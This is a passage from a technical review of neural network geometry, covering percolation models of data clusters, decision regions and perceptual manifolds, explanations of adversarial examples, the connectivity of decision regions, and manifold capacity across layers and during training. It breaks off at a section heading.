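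Part of the advantage may come from the number of inputs to each probe. For the single cluster, the raw data have 100 coordinates, the activations passed between blocks of layers have 256 numbers, and the activations inside a block have 1,024. Probes with more inputs had lower errors. A comparison with an untrained network of the same shape would show how much the training contributed. Brill and Carlson note that probes show only correlations, so the networks may not use the values that the probes recover. They did not train sparse autoencoders on these networks, and they leave the question of whether feature splitting and absorption would appear to future work.

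### How realistic the assumptions are

Random occupation is hard to reconcile with a lattice whose axes are pixel values. In a lattice with 100 axes, each site has 200 neighbors, and at the threshold an occupied site has only about one occupied neighbor on average. But a small change to one pixel in a photograph of a truck nearly always leaves a photograph of a truck, so most neighbors of a photograph would share its rule, and p would be far above the threshold. The axes would therefore have to be something more abstract, and Brill gives no procedure for finding them.

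The rules raise a similar difficulty, since one can describe any collection of rules as a single complicated rule. Brill requires each rule to be continuous, meaning that its output changes at a limited rate, but doesn't set one limit for all rules. Without a way to identify the rules and axes, researchers can't measure p for a real dataset.

The clusters are also very close together, even though they are separate pieces. With 100 axes, a site has 20,000 others exactly two steps away. At the threshold, about 100 of these are occupied, and on average only one of them belongs to the same cluster. A realistic training set contains a tiny fraction of the occupied sites, so the nearest examples from one cluster would usually be many steps apart. Methods that rely on gaps between dense groups, such as Kinger and colleagues' graphs, would probably not find these clusters without further information.

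Bonds in the model are all-or-nothing, although many concepts have some members that are more typical than others. Brill calls this an approximation and suggests bonds of varying strength. The model also simplifies by assigning each input to only one cluster, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat can't belong to both a dog cluster and a cat cluster. Brill and Carlson suggest that clusters with loops, which can occur above the threshold, might represent overlapping concepts.

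So far, the model agrees with real networks only qualitatively. Context-specific neurons and feature splitting both fit it, but neither is a test of the exponent of 5/2 or the dimension of 4. Brill lists the search for percolation clusters in natural data as future work.

Even if researchers found such clusters, they would not be manifolds. In a large cluster at the threshold, about 37% of the points are dead ends with one neighbor, 37% have two neighbors, and 26% are branching points with three or more. A branching point violates the definition of a manifold, as the crossing of a figure eight does. Cutting one bond also splits a cluster in two, whereas removing a single point never disconnects a connected four-dimensional manifold. The clusters therefore fit the claims of low dimension and separation, but not Brown and colleagues' formula. They are closer to Wang and Wang's CW complexes,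 because they are trees, which consist of points joined by lines. Common methods of estimating dimension could still give a value near 4, because they would not detect the branching.

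## Decision regions and the gap between them and the data

Researchers have used the term "class manifold" both for the set of photographs that people could take of cats and for the set of inputs that a network classifies as "cat". High test accuracy shows only that most photographs of cats lie inside the second set, the network's "cat" region. That region may also contain many other inputs, just as the "circle" region in the coin-tossing example takes up half of three-dimensional space.

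### Slices through the input space

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* measures such regions with random flat slices. In three-dimensional space, a random line nearly always meets a given plane, but two random lines nearly always miss each other. In general, two flat sets in D-dimensional space meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, and usually miss otherwise. The smallest slice that reliably meets an unknown flat set therefore has dimension equal to the set's codimension, which is D minus the set's dimension.

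Each trial starts from a training image outside the target class and a random d-dimensional slice through that image. Gradient descent then moves the image within the slice to make the network as confident as possible in the target class. The researchers ran ten trials for each value of d and found the d at which the confidence typically reached 50%. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, that d was below 72 for every class, so they estimated that each class's region has more than 3,000 dimensions, out of 3,072 in the input space.

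The rule about adding dimensions is exact only for flat sets that extend forever. For other sets, the chance of a hit also depends on size. The paper therefore uses a theorem by Yehoram Gordon to define an "effective dimension", which measures how large a region appears from a typical photograph. It projects the region onto a unit sphere around the starting image and squares the projection's average width over random directions, suitably scaled. A solid ball has dimension 3,072 however small it is, but its effective dimension is roughly 3,072 times the square of the ratio of its radius to its distance from the starting image. A ball whose radius is half that distance has an effective dimension of about 768, and one whose radius is a tenth of it has about 31.

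Regions measured this way grew with the number of training images and the width of the network. Shuffling the training labels or averaging the outputs of several networks shrank the regions. Among ordinary networks of eleven widths, those with higher-dimensional regions also handled static and other corruption in test images better.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the slicing method, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set

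{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the network's confidence in c for the input x. To sample this set, they start from an image of pure static, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the confidence, and reset any value that leaves the allowed range to 0 or 1. They stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%, or 80% for ImageNet. The table compares the samples with photographs, using the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate, which is only a lower bound for the network's samples.

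| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio: photographs | Participation ratio: network | TwoNN: photographs | TwoNN: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 | 21 to 23 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

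CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, converts each image and text into a vector and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Its perceptual manifold for a text is the set of images whose cosine with that text is at least 0.6. The manifolds for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" had practically the same dimensions as the manifold for a meaningless string of letters, and the images sampled from both look like static.

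Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between the network's samples and photographs "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that no person would put there. They also see this misalignment as the origin of adversarial examples (slightly altered images that a network misclassifies), because a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image.

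They illustrate the second point with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The image and the ellipsoid's center differ along each axis by an amount with variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so each of these contributes its full 1/6. In the other d directions, the center is typically √(d/6) away, and the ellipsoid itself covers R of that distance.

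In their simulation the radii range from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. When d is 10, the formula gives 510, almost the same as the 512 expected between two random images. When d is 3,060, it gives 2 + (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 13, although the paper's text gives about 50 for the full-dimensional case. The standard attack, which changes each value by up to 8/255, can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3, so it usually could not reach even this ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. With d still at 3,060 but R reduced to 1, the squared distance is 468.

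Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by accuracy under attack. As predicted, the more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Random images were also farther from the perceptual manifolds with lower participation ratios, with a squared distance close to zero for the highest ratios and about 600 for the lowest.

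### What the dimensions measure

Perceptual manifolds, like decision regions, have the full dimension of the input space because a network's confidence varies continuously. For CIFAR-10 networks, any nonempty perceptual manifold therefore has dimension 3,072, from the most fragile network to the most robust, which has a participation ratio of 250. So the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate must describe how the samples spread out within the set, not the dimension of the set itself.

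For the fragile networks, that spread comes mostly from the starting images. The values in pure static of CIFAR-10's size vary independently and by equal amounts, so its participation ratio is 3,072. Chance correlations in a sample of a million images would reduce the estimate to about 3,063. The samples from the fragile CIFAR-10 network gave about 3,060, so the procedure hardly changed the static before the network became confident. The same calculation for a million images of ImageNet's size gives about 130,800, again close to the measured value.

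If the researchers had started from photographs of trucks, a fragile network would have become confident in "cat" after an equally small change, and the samples would have had about the same participation ratio as truck photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs of other classes, but only to compare distances, which were slightly shorter than those from static. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that nearly every static image has a "cat" image close by, but weak evidence about the shape of the region. The result for the meaningless prompt fits this reading, since the starting static was equally varied for every prompt.

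The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the human counterpart of a perceptual manifold is the set of all images that a person would confidently call a cat. That set includes photographs with a trace of static added to every pixel, so it too has dimension 3,072. The two sets differ in which images they contain rather than in dimension, because people don't see cats in static.

For photographs, the paper on slicing gives a participation ratio of 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, while the newer paper gives about 10. But the paper on slicing also reports that 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance, which means the participation ratio can't exceed about 121. The newer figure is more believable, and all of these values are far below 3,060.

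A region can be close to every image and still be small. Suppose a flat boundary passes 1.74 from the center of the cube, which is the farthest the standard attack can move a CIFAR-10 image. The position of a random static image along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the region behind the boundary is about 1.74 from a typical static image but contains only about one static image in a billion. A billionth of the cube is still far more than anything people would call a cat, so it is very plausible that networks accept vastly more images than people do, but the measured dimensions don't show how many more.

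The thresholds create another problem by excluding most of the photographs that the sets are supposed to resemble. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on the test images they classify correctly, so a typical photograph of a cat lies outside their perceptual manifold for "cat". CLIP's threshold of 0.6 is about twice the cosine that matching photographs usually reach.

The two predictions tested on the 18 networks are not independent either. When the static has to move farther before a network becomes confident, it keeps less of its original even spread, which lowers the participation ratio. Training a network to withstand attacks also makes it harder to change its answer with a small step, so a robust network would have both longer distances and lower participation ratios even if dimension had no causal role. One network gets 43% of images right under attack although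 its participation ratio for "frog" is 3,016, so a network can be considerably robust without a much lower participation ratio.

The images are better evidence. For the most robust network shown, which has 71% accuracy under attack, some samples generated from random noise are recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer. These classes have some of the lowest participation ratios, at 140, 133 and 80 respectively. Nothing in the sampling procedure favors animal shapes, so they must come from the network.

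The slicing study found the opposite trend: networks with higher-dimensional decision regions tended to resist corruption better. Both results can be correct. The slicing study compared ordinary networks with each other, started from photographs and measured the size of a region as seen from those photographs. The later study included networks trained specifically against attacks and started from static. Together, the results suggest that no single "dimension of the decision region" determines how robust a network is.

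### The tube around the data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain why decision boundaries can lie close to the data, without measuring any decision region. They assume that each class lies on its own low-dimensional manifold, as in the multi-manifold hypothesis, and consider the tube of all points within a distance ε of a manifold. For a circle in three dimensions, this tube is a solid ring. A classifier is robust to every change of length up to ε only if it classifies the whole tube correctly, but ordinary training examples come only from the manifold at the tube's center. A network can therefore classify all the data correctly and still misclassify most of the tube.

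Training on altered images, which typically covers a ball of radius ε around each training example, helps less than one might expect. If the data form a flat two-dimensional sheet and the examples form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it, a bound in the paper implies that the balls cover at most π/D of the tube, or about 3% with 100 axes and 0.1% with 3,072. The fraction is small because, with many axes, most of the tube's volume is near its outer surface, and a ball centered on the sheet reaches that surface only directly above and below its center.

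If the argument is right, attacks should get easier as the codimension grows, and successful perturbations should point away from the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, using 1,000 training points on each, in codimensions up to 500. Networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew. The share of perturbations within 10° of perpendicular to the circle was 88% in codimension 1, 97% in codimension 10, 96% in codimension 100 and 93% in codimension 500.

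Only the first two of these percentages are strong evidence, because in high dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to a curve. A random direction falls within 10° of perpendicular about 11% of the time in codimension 1, 41% in codimension 10, 92% in codimension 100, and practically always in codimension 500.

Vulnerability to adversarial examples also depends on how a network classifies the regions between and around its training data, so codimension alone can't explain it. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, stayed almost perfectly accurate at every codimension on the images that fooled the networks. When the data are sampled densely enough, the region closest to each training example is long in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, so moving off the manifold rarely changes the label this classifier assigns.

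Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell mention an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the errors were on the spheres. The spheres have a codimension of only 1, and the training examples were too sparse to cover them. The tube argument concerns a different source of error, which remains even when a network classifies the whole manifold correctly.

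The same paper shows that the best boundary depends on how one measures distance, so it does not always run through the middle of the gap. For concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 500 dimensions, the boundary that best resists input changes of limited total length is a sphere of radius 2, midway between the classes. The boundary that best resists changes of limited size per coordinate comes within 0.12 of the inner sphere, so no boundary can be the best against both kinds of change.

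A boundary that stays near the middle of the gap also has to be more complex. A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces. In the plane, separating concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 takes at least three line segments, but keeping the boundary at least 0.9 from both circles takes at least eight. Fitting the data alone doesn't require the extra segments.

### The dimpled manifold

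Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that a decision boundary lies almost flat against the data, rather than standing like a wall between the classes as the multi-manifold picture suggests. They place all realistic images, whatever their class, on one low-dimensional manifold. One of their examples is a horizontal sheet at height 0.5 in a three-dimensional cube, with red and blue clusters arranged on it in a chessboard pattern. The trained network's boundary runs along the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.

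According to this model, the boundary first moves quickly towards the sheet during training, because every misclassified example pulls it closer. It then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each cluster on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the sheet, in which case a short perpendicular step is also enough to cross the boundary. Such a step looks like noise to people because it doesn't go towards real images of the other class.

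The model can also explain an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Simplified to two classes, the experiment starts with a network that can tell cats from guacamole. The researchers slightly alter each cat photograph until the network classifies it as guacamole, then label it "guacamole", and they do the reverse with the guacamole photographs. A new network trained only on these altered images still classifies many unaltered photographs correctly, even though the training labels look wrong to people.

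In the dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat photographs. The altered cats end up 2ε below their original positions. The new boundary has to pass above them because their label is now "guacamole". If it passes at the same distance ε, it ends up exactly where the old one was, and the unaltered cats are on the "cat" side again. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the result to real patterns in the images that predict the class but that people don't notice. The two explanations may be compatible, as Shamir and colleagues suggest.

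To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and rebuilds them from it. They compared the full length of each adversarial perturbation with the length of its component along the manifold. They also measured how much longer a perturbation has to be when it is confined to the manifold.

| Dataset | Manifold dimension | Pixel values | Length ratio, random direction | Length ratio, measured | Extra length on the manifold |
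|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

A ratio above the value for random directions would show that perturbations avoid the manifold, but only CIFAR-10's ratio is higher, and only slightly. The last column has nearly the same weakness. If a network's scores are roughly linear near an image and its most sensitive direction is unrelated to the manifold, restricting the attack to the manifold multiplies the perturbation's length by about the ratio for random directions. The measured increases are fairly close to that ratio on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and only about half of it on MNIST. These results mostly reflect the manifold's low dimension, so they don't show that the boundary lies along the manifold.

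The perturbations constrained to the manifold are more informative. On CIFAR-10, one turned a plane into a bird by recoloring it and shortening its wings. This supports the idea that meaningful changes lie along the manifold and noise-like ones lie off it.

Some evidence also suggests that networks are less sensitive in the directions in which real images differ. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found that near CIFAR-10 images the decision boundary is almost flat in most directions and curves strongly in a few, which are largely the same for different images. For a small network, the researchers collected 200 of these curved directions. A random vector has about 25% of its length in the subspace they span, an adversarial perturbation 64%, and the difference between two images only 10%. The network was also much more sensitive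 to noise in this subspace than to other noise.

The evidence for two training phases is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, and a boundary can be close to every image without running parallel to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why a perturbation that fools one network often fools another with a different design.

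Both explanations change how the multi-manifold hypothesis's claim about boundaries should be understood. A boundary may well separate two islands of data, with hardly any examples on the wrong side. But in an ordinary network, it passes so close to the islands that the width of the gap between them is almost useless for judging how safe an image is from misclassification.

### Whether a region is in one piece

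Experiments have found no sign that each class's region is split into many fragments, even though the boundaries pass close to every image. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of inputs that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, assigned to the same class, and looked for paths between them within the class's region. Their algorithm first tries the straight line. If the line leaves the region and its midpoint has the wrong label, the algorithm makes the smallest change that moves the midpoint back into the region. It then repeats the process on each half.

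They tried 1,000 pairs of photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one input was a photograph of another class altered to fool the network, and 1,000 in which one input was altered static. The algorithm found a nearly straight path every time, but the regions are not convex. Random mixtures of two photographs stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually left it.

A thousand successes in connecting pairs of points make it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of such pairs are unconnected, but a region could still have very small separate parts. The algorithm also checks only sample points along each path, so it could miss a thin strip of another class between them.

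Later experiments found similar results. In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) joined all 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images they examined, 19 by straight lines and 6 by curves. They also found paths for every pair in the first hidden layer and the last layer. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the network's loss must stay below a chosen limit along the whole path. With a low limit, the network must remain confident throughout, which is closer to a test of whether a perceptual manifold is connected.

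A connected region can still have holes, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether closed loops can shrink to a point without leaving the region. They joined four images of the same predicted class into a loop and stretched a mesh of small patches across it. If a corner inside the mesh had the wrong label, they moved it back into the region. They subdivided the patches until each one passed a grid of checks or became smaller than about half a brightness level per pixel.

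The method filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, it correctly left unfilled every loop around a hole with a radius of half a brightness level or more, but it missed holes half that size. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. Training may not explain the whole difference, because Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust the scores of the untrained networks, which otherwise put almost every image in one class.

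Regions are guaranteed to be connected only in narrow networks. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that regions are connected if no layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it, given certain conditions on the weights and the activation function. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) specifies that the activation function must be strictly increasing, which ReLU is not. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that two layers can be enough to produce disconnected regions. Image networks are usually wide enough to have disconnected regions. For example, the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network maps 3,072 inputs to 65,536 outputs. The theorem therefore does not explain the connected regions found in practice, which result from training or from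 some other aspect of the networks' structure.

A decision region can be connected even when the data inside it form separate islands, so a path through the region is not evidence that the data are connected. If jets and biplanes form two islands, for example, the "airplane" region can join them through images that nobody would photograph. Fawzi and colleagues' paths from photographs to altered static show that a region does include such images.

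The results count against a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which a network gives every island its own region of input space. At the level of labels, networks seem to have one large region per class, and these regions together fill the whole input space. If a network distinguishes jets from biplanes without having labels for them, the difference must be in its activations.

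## How layers make manifolds separable

A classifier's last step scores each class with a weighted sum of the final layer's activations. The boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal, so it is flat in the space of those activations, however curved it is in the input space. To separate two classes, the earlier layers therefore have to move their manifolds (the sets of activations each class produces) onto opposite sides of a flat boundary.

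### Two circles and a flat boundary

Suppose two classes lie on concentric circles in the plane, with radii 1 and 3. No straight line separates them, although the gap between them is wide. If the outer circle lies on one side of a line, so does every average of its points, and these averages fill the disk that contains the inner circle. In general, a flat boundary separates two sets only if it also separates their convex hulls. A set's convex hull consists of all weighted averages of its points.

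One layer with four neurons is enough to make the two circles linearly separable. If the neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), their outputs add up to |x| + |y|. This sum is at most about 1.41 on the inner circle and at least 3 on the outer one, so the flat boundary where the outputs add up to 2 separates the classes. In the original plane, this boundary is a diamond around the inner circle.

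Each circle is still a closed loop after this layer, because no two points of the plane produce the same four outputs. A second layer with the single neuron ReLU(|x| + |y| − 2) simplifies the shapes by sending the inner circle to the point 0 and the outer circle to the segment from 1 to about 2.24. Classes can thus become separable before their shapes become simpler.

The first layer works partly because it has more neurons than the plane has axes. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) relates the benefit of wide layers to the fact that any knot in three dimensions can be untied in four. Two interlocked rings can also be separated in four dimensions. A layer only needs to compute a fourth coordinate that is higher on one ring than on the other, and a flat boundary then fits between them.

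### Manifold capacity

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, worked out how many class manifolds a layer of a given width can keep separable. (Their "perceptual manifolds" are sets of activations, whereas Salvatore and colleagues use the term for sets of inputs.) They give each of P manifolds in a layer of N neurons a random label, +1 or −1, and ask whether a flat boundary through the origin can separate the +1 manifolds from the −1 manifolds. When P and N are large, the probability that such a boundary exists drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P/N rises past a certain value, called the manifold capacity, α.

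If each manifold is a single point in general position, an exact count is possible. Of the 2^P ways to label P points, a flat boundary can produce

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 100 neurons, this covers practically all labelings of 150 points, exactly half the labelings of 200, and fewer than one in a thousand labelings of 250. The capacity for points is therefore 2.

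At the other extreme, each manifold is an infinite flat set of dimension D. The boundary can keep such a set on one side only by running parallel to it, which uses up D of the N dimensions. P sets use up PD dimensions, leaving N − PD in which to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). A layer can therefore separate a number of manifolds proportional to its width, even if every manifold is infinitely large.

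Manifolds of ordinary size fall between these limits. The boundary with the widest margin is perpendicular to a weighted sum of anchor points, at most one from the convex hull of each manifold. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds move or change labels, and the spread of its positions defines two quantities. The effective radius R is the root mean square distance of the anchor points from the manifold's center, divided by the center's distance from the origin. The effective dimension D is the average squared component of a random Gaussian vector along the direction from the center to the anchor point. For a small ball, R is its relative radius and D is its dimension.

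When D is above about 5, Chung and colleagues found that the capacity depends almost entirely on these two numbers:

α ≈ 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)], where κ = √(D / (1 + 1/R²))

Here φ(κ) is the height of the standard bell curve at κ, and Φ(κ) is the probability of a value below κ. For large κ, the formula reduces to α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

If the manifolds are balls with D = 25 and R = 1, then κ = √12.5, or about 3.54, and the capacity is 0.074, so 1,000 neurons can separate about 74 balls. If the radius shrinks to 0.2, κ falls to 0.98 and the same neurons can separate about 530. This number approaches 2,000 as the balls shrink to points and 39 as they grow into infinite flat sets. Balls begin to behave like points only when R is below about 1/√D. A smaller radius can offset a higher dimension. For example, balls with D = 50 and R = 0.5 have the same capacity as balls with D = 20 and R = 1.

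A manifold's effective dimension can differ from its intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through fifty dimensions has intrinsic dimension 1, but a flat boundary must have the curve's whole convex hull on one side, and that hull is fifty-dimensional. The effective dimension can also be lower than the number of axes, because short axes may have little effect. One of the paper's examples is an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. Its effective dimension is about 14 when the ellipsoid is small, but rises towards 200 as it grows, because the short axes then begin to limit where the boundary can go.

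Random labels are also a harder test than most classifiers face, since a network with 1,000 classes usually has to separate one class from the other 999. If a fraction f of the manifolds has the rarer label, the capacity for points grows roughly like 1/(f|log f|), which is far above 2 when f is 1/1,000. For manifolds, this gain appears only if fR² is much smaller than 1. Capacity measured with random labels therefore indicates how well a layer would support an arbitrary task rather than the one the network learned.

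### Measurements across layers

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each class they used either all of its roughly 1,000 images or the 10% that scored highest, and repeated the measurements on five sets of 50 classes. For the high-scoring images in AlexNet, the effective dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 by the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8.

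With these values, the capacity formula gives about 0.019 at the pixels and 0.11 at the last layer, a sixfold increase. Random groups of images provide a baseline. With P groups of M unrelated points each, the boundary has to separate MP points, so the capacity is 2/M, or 0.02 for 100 images per class. At the pixels, the classes were therefore hardly easier to separate than random groups. By the last layers, capacity was about ten times the random baseline, and most of the increase came late in the network.

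Training probably caused the improvement, based on two controls. In an untrained network with the same architecture, capacity and geometry barely improved. In the trained network, randomly reassigning images to classes eliminated the improvement. Cohen and colleagues also replaced each class manifold with a ball of the same radius and dimension, and the capacity was nearly the same. When the balls had the measured dimension but kept the radius measured at the pixel level, they reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones, so the fall in dimension contributed more than the fall in radius.

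The individual operations often have opposing effects. ReLU usually reduced the radius and the correlation between class centers but raised the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small patch, reduced the radius and dimension but usually raised the correlation. Only trained sequences of these operations gave a consistent improvement. Schulte and Rügamer proved that such layers can't raise the pointwise dimension, but they can still raise the effective dimension. For example, folding a curve into new directions raises its effective dimension while its pointwise dimension stays at 1.

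The researchers also tested manifolds made by shifting or shearing a single picture, which are smooth by construction. Capacity increased almost 100-fold from the pixels to the last layer for the most strongly altered pictures. However, a manifold made from one picture is only a small part of a class, so these results don't show that the full class is smooth or connected.

### Geometry during training

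The original theory assumes that the manifolds are placed independently of each other. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits GLUE ("Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency") with removing this assumption. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced GLUE for recordings of brain activity and applied it to more than seven neuroscience datasets.

GLUE defines capacity directly from measured activations. It projects the manifolds onto random subspaces and finds the smallest number of dimensions, N_crit, at which a flat boundary still separates them at least half the time. The capacity is P/N_crit. According to *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, this capacity describes how many randomly chosen neurons a simple readout would need, rather than how well the best decoder could do with all of them. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with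 Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the definition from labels to continuous quantities.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used these measures to follow networks through training. In "lazy" training, a network improves while its hidden layers barely change, and in "rich" training the hidden layers change substantially. The researchers controlled richness with a scale factor and found that capacity rose more in richer training. For a simplified two-layer network, they also proved that capacity after one training step increases with the learning rate, and that accuracy increases with capacity.

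As the image classifier VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy leveled off early but the geometry of its class manifolds kept changing. The manifolds first shrank, then became more aligned with each other, then less aligned, and finally their centers moved further apart in direction. The published curves rescale each measure from 0 to 1, so they show the order of these changes but not how much each one mattered.

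Networks can also reach the same capacity in different ways, so capacity alone is a poor guide to the shape of the classes. In two-layer networks, very rich training first reduced both radius and dimension, then the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. In recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks, the initial weights affected whether the manifolds ended up wide with few dimensions or narrow with many, although the final capacities were about the same.

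Applications to language models are more recent. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks capacity over time as a model reasons, instead of from layer to layer, and describes the use of manifold capacity for language models as still at an early stage.

### Whether geometry predicts failure on new classes

Making the training classes easier to separate can make other classes harder to separate. Chou, Le and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new linear classifier for CIFAR-100 to their last-layer activations. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose as training became richer but dropped sharply in the richest setting, even though CIFAR-10 accuracy did not drop. In that setting, the CIFAR-100 manifolds had become wider in VGG-11 and higher-dimensional in ResNet-18.

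Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, asked whether one can predict such failures from the original classes alone. Their version of the capacity formula adds a third quantity, the utility Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Separating randomly placed points takes about one neuron for every two points, but without Ψ the formula would imply that manifolds shrunk to points need none. Ψ therefore has to fall towards zero as the radius does. A low Ψ means that the network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them. Neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a single point, is the extreme case.

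The researchers trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the optimizer and the random seed. Every network had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then fitted linear classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to the frozen activations. Networks with lower D and Ψ on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes, and these two measures predicted performance more strongly and consistently than CIFAR-10 accuracy did. The ordinary participation ratio was also a strong predictor, so the result does not depend entirely on GLUE.

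The next test used 20 ImageNet architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers predicted that whichever set had both higher D and higher Ψ would do better on nine other image datasets. This prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%.

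These percentages overstate the value of the geometry. The 126 comparisons cover 14 architectures, and the prediction favored the older weights for 13 of them. According to the paper's results, always choosing the older weights, which ignores geometry, would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%), seven fewer than the geometric rule. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to one family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence.

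The result also holds only for new classes. When the researchers corrupted images of the original classes, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although not a fully reliable one. Low D and Ψ are therefore signs that a network has specialized in its training classes, not that it is fragile in general.

### Gaps that come from training

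Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain how a network can push classes apart even if the data have no gap between them. They assume that the support of the data distribution is connected and that the classes overlap, so some inputs are ambiguous. They show that minimizing the usual training loss, averaged over the whole distribution, requires maximizing the information the activations carry about the class. In wide networks, this means the activations should change quickly where the class probabilities change quickly, and slowly elsewhere.

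Two bell curves on a line give a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose they represent two equally common classes, centered at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 1. The probability p of the second class at position x is then 1/(1 + e^−4x). The Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the class probabilities are to small changes in x, is 16p(1 − p). It equals 4 at the boundary and about 0.005 at either center. Distances scale with the square root of the Fisher information, so a network whose activations match these distances would stretch the line about 27 times as much at the boundary as at the centers.

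Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found approximately this match in networks trained on bell-curve data and on MNIST. They also showed that stretching is generally greatest near the boundary rather than exactly on it, unless the classes have the same spread.

If some handwritten digits form a bridge between the 4s and the 9s, this stretching can leave the bridging digits so far apart that a sample of activations appears to have a gap. Two groups can therefore be well separated in feature space even if they belong to a single connected piece in input space.

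### Pieces and holes

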